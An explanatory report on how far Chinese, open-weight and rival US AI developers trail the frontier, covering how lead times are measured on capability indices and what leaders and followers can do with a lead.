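# Lead times among frontier AI developers and their effect on the choices of leaders and followers

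## What a lead is and what it can be used for

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the rest of the industry follows some months behind. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The developer with the most capable system is the leader, and any developer behind it is a follower. The gap between them affects safety because safety work takes time. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind can hold a new system back for months of testing and still come first, which it could not do if the rival were three weeks behind. The gap also affects whether followers hurry, copy or turn to a different business.

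In December 2026 the leading developers are three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) places Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another widely used scale, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Elon Musk's xAI is another US competitor. The main Chinese followers are Moonshot, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba and DeepSeek, but *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) counts dozens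 of Chinese contenders that take turns leading the Chinese field. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

### Months and points

A lead, or lead time, is the number of months the follower needs to reach the capability level the leader has now. The capability gap is the difference between their levels on a given date. If the leader is at 160 points today and the follower is at 152, the gap is 8 points. On a graph of capability against time, the gap is the vertical distance between the two curves today, and the lead is the horizontal distance from the leader's current position to the point where the follower's curve reaches 160.

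The length of a lead in months depends on how fast the follower improves. A follower gaining 16 points a year closes an 8-point gap in six months, while one gaining 24 needs four months and one gaining 8 needs twelve. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to ECI scores in July 2026 and estimated gains of 16.2 points a year for Z.AI and 13.8 for Moonshot. At those rates, an 8-point gap is a lead of just under six months over Z.AI and about seven over Moonshot.

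When a follower reaches the leader's present level, it is still behind, because the leader has advanced in the meantime. If a leader at 160 points gains 16 a year and a follower at 152 gains 24, the follower reaches 160 after four months but catches up with the leader only after a year, when both are at 176. If both gain 16 points a year, the follower never catches up.

Nobody can yet observe a lead defined this way, because it depends on the follower's future progress. Most published figures therefore measure the time since the leader passed the follower's present level. scaling01 calls the first measure the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap. If progress follows straight lines, the forward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the follower's speed from now on, and the backward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the leader's past speed. The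 two are equal when the follower retraces the leader's path at the leader's pace. If the follower speeds up from 16 to 24 points a year, the forward-looking gap falls from six months to four, while the backward-looking gap stays at six.

Real curves also rise in steps, because developers release models weeks or months apart. Between its own releases, a follower falls a month further behind with each month that passes, then makes up several months at once when it releases a new model. A single scale also hides differences between subjects, so which company leads can depend on the kind of work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

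### Models, compute and customers

Most comparisons cover released models, because outsiders can test them. A developer's lead in models that it uses internally but has not released can be longer or shorter than the visible one. Epoch AI cautions that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. A follower that matched the leader's newest public model on the day it launched could still be well behind the model that the leader's own engineers were using.

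Some models fall between the two categories. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos.

An advantage in compute, the chips and running time that developers use to train, study and serve AI models, is measured as a ratio rather than in months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 at more than ten times that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. More compute lets a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users, so a compute advantage helps predict how long a lead in models is likely to last.

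The developer with the most capable model can lose customers while keeping its full technical lead. A high benchmark score does not amount to revenue or distribution, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out, and a cheaper model that companies use can earn its maker more than a better one. In 2026, businesses worried about cost found that they did not need the most advanced model for most tasks and moved some of the work to cheap open-weight models from China, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*.

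Leads also differ in how long they last. A persistent lead lasts through several rounds of new models. The United States has had one over China. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer, and Chinese models have stayed some months behind. No single American company has held a lead as persistently. When Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described the frontier as having changed hands "again". A company that expects to lose first place next month has less of a lead to protect, and also less of one to give up for other goals.

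### What a leader can do with the months

A leader can spend months of its lead on safety work or delay, which lets the follower come closer. Some of that time could go to testing. Outside testers often share a single access point with tight usage caps and cannot run large or thorough evaluations before a model goes on sale, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Other months could go to research into why a system misbehaves and how to correct it. How ambitious that research can be depends on the time available, and *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies on that basis. (Misalignment is the problem of AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend.) Strong international cooperation might give ten years, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading company with only its own lead might have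 two to nine months, in which Greenblatt's plan is to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, possibly with makeshift methods. In the plan with the least support, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

The leader can instead use the months to earn more. It can charge a higher price while nobody else sells an equal model, and sign up customers who may be slow to switch later. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while Meta's Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks, costs $0.10. Safety measures can reduce these earnings even when they cause no delay. Mint reports that some customers balked at the guardrails Anthropic put on Fable 5 in June 2026.

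A leader can also try to widen its lead. A company with the best models and the most compute can set more of those models to work on its own research, and Epoch AI thinks this could increase the capability gap even if the ratio of compute between leader and follower stayed fixed. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by closing loopholes in export controls on chips and by stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for a longer national lead to allow more time to manage risks and give more leverage in international negotiations. A leader can coherently plan to widen its lead now and use it later, but the same researchers and chips cannot do both at once.

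Finally, a leader can withhold a model, keeping it in-house or selling it only to selected customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Withholding a model is different from slowing research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk made this distinction in September 2026, when he answered a call for a slower frontier by saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to deploy new capabilities. A leader that withholds a model while training the next one gives up sales, and its lead in released models shrinks. Its lead in unreleased models need not shrink, and may even grow, because followers cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot access. Withholding protects the public from misuse of that model, but it does nothing about dangers that arise inside the company, where the model is already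 running.

### What a follower can do

The most direct response is to speed up, with more compute, more researchers or better ideas. Epoch AI suggests that a company short of compute has more reason to try a risky method that would save a lot of it, whereas a company planning an enormous training run tends to stay with methods it trusts. Speeding up still requires chips, and Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, has been looking for more in Europe as US rules tighten, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

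Copying a method is easier than inventing it. Researchers change employers and talk to one another, published work contains hints, and once others hear that a method works, they know where to look. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Distillation is another way to copy. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately would still need a new training run. Epoch AI assumes, for the sake of argument, that this takes about three months, and the leader would keep working during that time.

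A follower can appear closer to the leader by testing less, but the time this saves is hard to measure. scaling01 guesses that US companies test more thoroughly than Chinese ones and that the true gap between them could be a month longer as a result. If so, a follower that matched the leader's testing would fall a month further behind. The time saved is a larger share of the gap when the gap is short.

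Some followers compete on price, offering most of the capability for much less money. Others stop pursuing the frontier and build models for purposes that do not require it. Thinking Machines, a US company, released a small open-weight model in November 2026 that scored 20 on the index on which Fable 5.2 scores 65; Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it among the best available for the amount of computation it uses. A developer in this position may have little reason to hurry when the leader releases something new. Because it is in a different market, counting it as a competitor overstates the pressure on the leader.

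### Racing, pacing and the safety margin

Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means advancing capability only as fast as safety work advances. The term "pacing" became widely used through *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Amodei is not calling for a halt, and he expects progress to still seem fast. He also distinguishes a "race to the bottom", in which commercial incentives make the dangers worse, from a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

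A leader's safety margin limits how much pacing it can do on its own. The margin is the delay it can accept for safety before a follower overtakes it. If the leader is at 160 points and the follower is at 152 and gaining 16 points a year, the lead is six months. If the leader then stops all capability work for four months, the follower gains a little over 5 points and reaches about 157. The remaining gap of under 3 points is a lead of two months. If the leader stopped for six months, the follower would draw level.

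If both companies normally gain 16 points a year, a leader that works at half speed for eight months loses the same four months of its lead and again ends up two months ahead.

The calculation assumes that the follower does not speed up and learns nothing from the leader. If the follower responds to the pause by raising its pace to 24 points a year, it reaches 160 after four months and the leader has no lead left. If the follower keeps its old pace but copies something from the leader that saves it a month of work, the leader keeps a lead of one month instead of two. The calculation will also be off if the starting figure is wrong, for instance because the follower has an unreleased model that the leader does not know about.

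A leader's margin also depends on which follower it is measured against. A company six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and one month ahead of a competitor in California has a margin of one month if it acts alone, and six if the Californian competitor agrees to slow down with it. Amodei's position follows the same reasoning. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. The size of a lead determines the longest delay that keeps the leader in front, but a government or company that wants to keep some of that lead in reserve, whether three months or twelve, has to choose the amount on other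 grounds.

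## How far open-weight and Chinese models trail the frontier

Published estimates for 2026 alone put the best open-weight or Chinese models anywhere from a couple of weeks to ten months behind the frontier. Much of the disagreement comes from measurement choices, above all which tests to use and when to count a follower as having caught up.

The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap overlap heavily. Epoch AI finds that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while American frontier models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private. But the two gaps can differ. In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American model that Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open-weight gap was zero for about seven weeks, while China was still months behind.

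### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark cannot track the gap for long, because nearly every model fails it when it is new and the best models all score close to 100% after several rounds of releases. The ECI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. No model has to take every benchmark. As long as enough models have taken overlapping sets, the overlaps show which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher score for doing well on those. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the full method.

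Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula connecting them is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. By the same formula, if the leader scores 50% on both tests, a follower 8 capability points behind should score about 16% on ARC-AGI and 35% on WeirdML.

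Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the observed scores. The units are arbitrary, so it sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, because results near the floor or ceiling carry little information. This requirement can exclude the newest models. In October 2025 Epoch AI did not have enough results for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, so it warned that the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was.

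*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that benchmark scores reflect more than one dimension of capability and fits four separate skills, whereas a single scale assumes that a more capable model is more capable at everything. A Chinese model that is strong at coding and weak at abstract reasoning gets one Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score somewhere in between, so its estimated gap to the frontier in months may be wrong for both skills.

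### From points to months

The frontier on any day is the highest score among models released by then. The follower's gap on that day is the number of months since the frontier was last at or below the follower's best score to date. The headline figure is the average of these daily gaps over a period.

A backward-looking gap measures how long ago the frontier passed the follower's current level, so a new model from the leader barely changes it at first. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. On 21 April, K2.6 was therefore about five months behind the frontier and 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model that week. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap in points rose to 7.8,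 while the gap in time grew by only two days.

A follower's score almost never equals that of an earlier frontier model, so scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag, using Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting from the weaker model's release gives 5.3 months, which is slightly too long because K3 is slightly better than that model. Counting from the stronger model's release gives 4.4 months, which is too short because K3 has not reached its score. The third method fits a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measures the time between the lines, which gives 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. However, they smooth over sudden improvements,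 so they may understate the progress of a model that breaks the trend.

Which neighbouring frontier model is used to measure a trailing model's lag matters more when frontier releases are far apart than when they come every few weeks. K2.6 falls between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, so its lag could be more than eight months measured from GPT-5 or five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

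Scores are also estimates, with error margins of several points, so an analyst has to decide whether a near miss counts. An analyst who allowed a tolerance of 2.6 points would count K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. The next frontier models above that score date from 5 February, so the gap on 21 April would shrink from five months to two and a half.

### Epoch AI's results

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average three and a half months behind closed ones. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. For each capability level, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that level. It counted two models as tied if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as having caught up after about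 14 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

Epoch AI's May 2026 update found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months on average and by 8 points on its index. For this update, Epoch AI measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This is a lenient test, and when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

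The one-month difference between these two results is weak evidence that the gap grew, because four months lies well inside the October interval and the later figure covers only five months of releases, averaged differently.

Dividing the 8-point gap by the pace of progress gives a second estimate of the lag in months. At 15 points a year, a round figure between scaling01's trends for OpenAI (14.3) and Z.AI, the estimate is 6.4 months. The gap's confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 5.6 to 8.8 months.

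The 6.4-month estimate is more than 50% longer than Epoch AI's headline figure of four months, although both come from the same scores. For 8 points to equal four months, the frontier would have had to gain 24 points a year. It gained 9.4 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 a year. Most of the difference between the estimates arises because Epoch AI counts a follower as level with a model two or three points above it, which shortens the lag by about two months. Without this allowance for ties, Epoch AI's figure would be six months. The small remaining difference is about what one would expect from using a straight line to approximate a frontier that moves in jumps.

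Both figures are correct because they use different tests for catching up. The best open-weight model might plausibly equal the frontier model from four months earlier, but the most recent frontier it has actually passed is from six months earlier. Six months is the better starting point for a company working out how long it can delay, because under the more generous four-month test, uncertainty about the follower's score shortens the measured lag.

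Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. It counted a Chinese model as level only if it came within one ECI point, a stricter rule than it used for open-weight models. The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year. The average gap is twice the open-weight figure for nearly the same period, partly because of the stricter rule and partly because Meta's models kept the open-weight frontier closer to the closed one in 2024 than Chinese developers could have alone.

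### The same models on other tests

Other evaluators have used different tests to estimate how far some of the same Chinese models trail the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI also uses item response theory, but works from individual questions and weights the five fields equally. Two months later it published a similar *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, has assessed only cyber skills. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, took scores from the Artificial Analysis index and counted the months since a closed model first scored at least as high.

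| Follower model | Estimate by | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, from DeepSeek's figures | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | CAISI's own suite | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | CAISI's suite, all fields | About 6 |
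| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | CAISI's cyber tests | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | UK AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |

K3's two rows are the most informative because the same person used the same method for both, and changing the index more than tripled the estimated lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag varies even more, by a factor of four.

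### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark. Some of these questions end up in training data by accident, and developers can also train their models on similar problems and keep the changes that raise the score. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because outsiders cannot see the questions.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The gap was wider on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a largely private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. V4 Pro was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. In its own report, DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and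 GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The developer's and CAISI's assessments also differed for GLM-5.2 in June. Z.AI placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The most direct comparison of public and private tests covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It treats each benchmark separately, dividing it into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measuring the time between the first closed model to cross a step and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such lags, the comparison estimates that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks in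 spring 2026 and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Tuning to public tests is the obvious explanation for the difference, and Epoch AI gives it as a reason its own four-month figure may be too low. It is less clear how much of the difference it explains. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear always just behind the best closed models. But Lambert calls it naive to attribute their results to that alone, and considers the models strong, though less robust on long tasks.

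Some of the gap on private tests may also be an artefact of the testing. To keep their questions secret from the Chinese developer, testers often send them to an outside hosting company, where models sometimes perform slightly worse than on their developer's own systems. OpenAI has had access to some of the non-public problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and parts of ARC-AGI have passed through the closed developers' systems during testing. Both would make the closed models look better than they are. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself, and it checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. It still found a lag of eight months.

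CAISI probably has a political agenda, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. But it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and its estimate of the gap matches the private half of the 17-benchmark comparison, which has no connection with the government. The Decoder also compares CAISI's chart, which shows Chinese models falling further behind, with one from Artificial Analysis, which shows the gap staying about the same. The widening did not continue in CAISI's next assessment, which put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, then six months old.

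### Which tasks count

Even without any tuning, the choice of tasks can decide the result. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested either vision or agentic work. As scaling01 points out, none covered cybersecurity, biology or handling very long documents, and the set included little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

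The Artificial Analysis index has a similar tilt, with agent tasks and short coding problems making up 58% of its weight. It does not adjust for how hard each benchmark is or how well each one separates strong models. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general capability. If that is right, K3 was about six weeks behind the frontier on the work most customers pay for and about five months behind on a wider range of tasks.

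Tests at the other extreme are too easy to show a gap. On problems from a Stanford high-school mathematics tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, scored 95%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Averaging over many easy tests makes a follower look level with the leader. Item response theory reduces this problem because tests that nearly every strong model passes have little influence on its ranking of those models.

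Cyber tests bear on whether a leader has a safety reason to hold a model back. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short, narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on long simulated attacks. Its internal tests had put earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind, so by this measure the gap had narrowed. Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did better, but still fell short of the frontier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven in ten for the best models, so a follower can be well behind on average and still occasionally complete a dangerous attack.

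### What votes show

The claim that China has caught up rests largely on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, relied on these votes when it described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". Kimi K3's results then seemed to support this. In July, just a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 drew level with it in the general text ranking and passed the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Kimi K3 also ranked first for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5.

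Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

Arena votes measure which answer people prefer, which can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is in capability. Many requests are easy enough that both models answer well, so tone, layout or length can decide the vote. On hard requests, voters who could not solve the problem themselves may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. Few voters will wait several hours for a model to finish a task, and the best models have pulled ahead on tasks of that length. Two models can therefore tie on Arena even if one is much better at harder work. A week after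 K3's launch, the American and British testers found it far behind at attacking a network. This does not contradict the votes, because K3 could write as pleasing an answer as Sol, and probably a better web page, without being able to do everything Sol could.

Arena may well be the more relevant measure for a company worried about losing customers, but it is little help in estimating how long a leader could delay a model whose dangers lie in long, difficult tasks.

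### The latest figures

The most recent comparison on a broad index is from the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap was 9 points, with GLM-5.2 at 51 and Fable 5 at 60.

Part of the apparent doubling of the gap in five months reflects a change in how it was measured. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before, and that Chinese models did somewhat worse on the benchmarks it added, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The effect is visible in the score of K3.1 Pro, which was lower in November than GLM-5.2's was in June, even though K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, had clearly beaten GLM-5.2 in July. Scores from before and after the change cannot be compared directly, and the index's points do not convert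 to months at the ECI's rate. The American models did improve over the autumn, so some of the widening is probably real.

The latest estimates of the gap in months come from narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October 2026 result from the cyber version of the ECI, in which the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, published on 23 September, found a gap of about seven months. For open-weight models in general, Mozilla estimated three to six months in September. Tom's Hardware forecasts that tighter limits on chips and distillation could stretch this to nine months.

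Six to seven months is therefore the most recent measured lag, and it agrees with the May figure from Epoch AI's general index under the strict rule. That lag is backward-looking, but in July scaling01 made a forward-looking estimate of when Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, about 161 ECI points. Moonshot's trend reaches that level on 23 December 2026, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches it on 7 March 2027. scaling01 puts the gaps at about nine and eleven months, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement in April. Counted from K3's announcement on 16 July, the wait is a little over five months on Moonshot's trend and nearly eight on the trend for all Chinese models.

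## How far apart the leading US developers are, counting unreleased models

Estimates that Chinese developers lag by six or seven months compare their models with the best American model, whichever company made it. The American companies are much closer to one another. Since 2024, none of them has kept first place for as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The gaps are short enough that counting unreleased models can change the order.

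### First place since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and kept the lead for most of a year. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, with test results slightly above GPT-4's, and put it on sale in February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. Rivals took about nine months to announce a model as good as GPT-4 and about eleven to sell one. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version, so matching the original GPT-4 did not by itself end OpenAI's lead.

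From April 2024 to early 2026, the best models gained about 15 ECI points a year, steadily enough that any score can be converted to the date when the trend line passed it. The table shows each company's best and worst position relative to that line.

| Developer | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months behind (September 2024) |
| Google | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months behind (May 2024) |
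| Anthropic | 1.2 months behind (February 2025) | 7.1 months behind (February 2025) |
| xAI | 1.0 month behind (July 2025) | 11.5 months behind (April 2025) |
| Meta | 5.0 months behind (July 2024) | 19.5 months behind (February 2026) |

Google and Anthropic each had both the largest and the smallest lag within a single month, because one release took each company from seven months behind to roughly level. Both companies already had the stronger models in the days before releasing them, so part of their measured lag was only a delay in release.

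The lead on the ECI changed hands repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-5 held it for a little over three months from August 2025, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Google led for about three weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and OpenAI then had the highest-scoring public model for most of the time until June 2026. The commercial order was different. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes Google as the company to beat after the autumn of 2025 and Anthropic as the one in control by spring 2026, when it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. Several business customers told Axios that they now avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

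### The five companies in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 points on the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the two companies' best public models were tied again by late November, at about 174. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives release dates of 9 November for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 17 November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If both models scored about 174 at launch, Anthropic led alone for eight days.

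Differences of a point or two between these companies' scores mean little, because the scores change when Epoch AI refits its scale to new results. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored 166 and 164 when Lee compared them, and 169 and 166 by October, although neither model had become more capable.

Google caught up quickly in the autumn. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, roughly the level OpenAI had reached in March, so Google was about six months behind. Argon scored 166 on 13 October, matching the best score before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, which put Google about a month behind. Google also briefly led the Artificial Analysis index. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (Linford, 2026) reported a score of 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon on 29 October, and Fable 5.2 passed it less than two weeks later.

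Meta has also closed much of the gap it had in February. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for the leaders, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 50, so Meta was about three months behind by that measure. The February figure of 19.5 months comes from a different scale, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

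xAI is harder to place, because fewer of the published comparisons include it. One that does, in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, tests whether models can follow long company policies while doing office work. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 44%, behind Opus 5.5 (52.3%) and Fable 5.1 (47.1%) but ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (36.6%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (33.9%). A single test from a company that sells training data is thin evidence, and it does not convert into months.

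### Different tasks, different leaders

The choice of tests can create or remove a lead of this size. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led it 66 to 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become too easy, and the scores changed to 57 and 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and both models scored 53, though neither had changed.

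The gap between the two companies' November models also varies with the kind of work tested. Epoch AI gave models realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at an average of 65%. When Hong then tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two tie on Epoch AI's general index.

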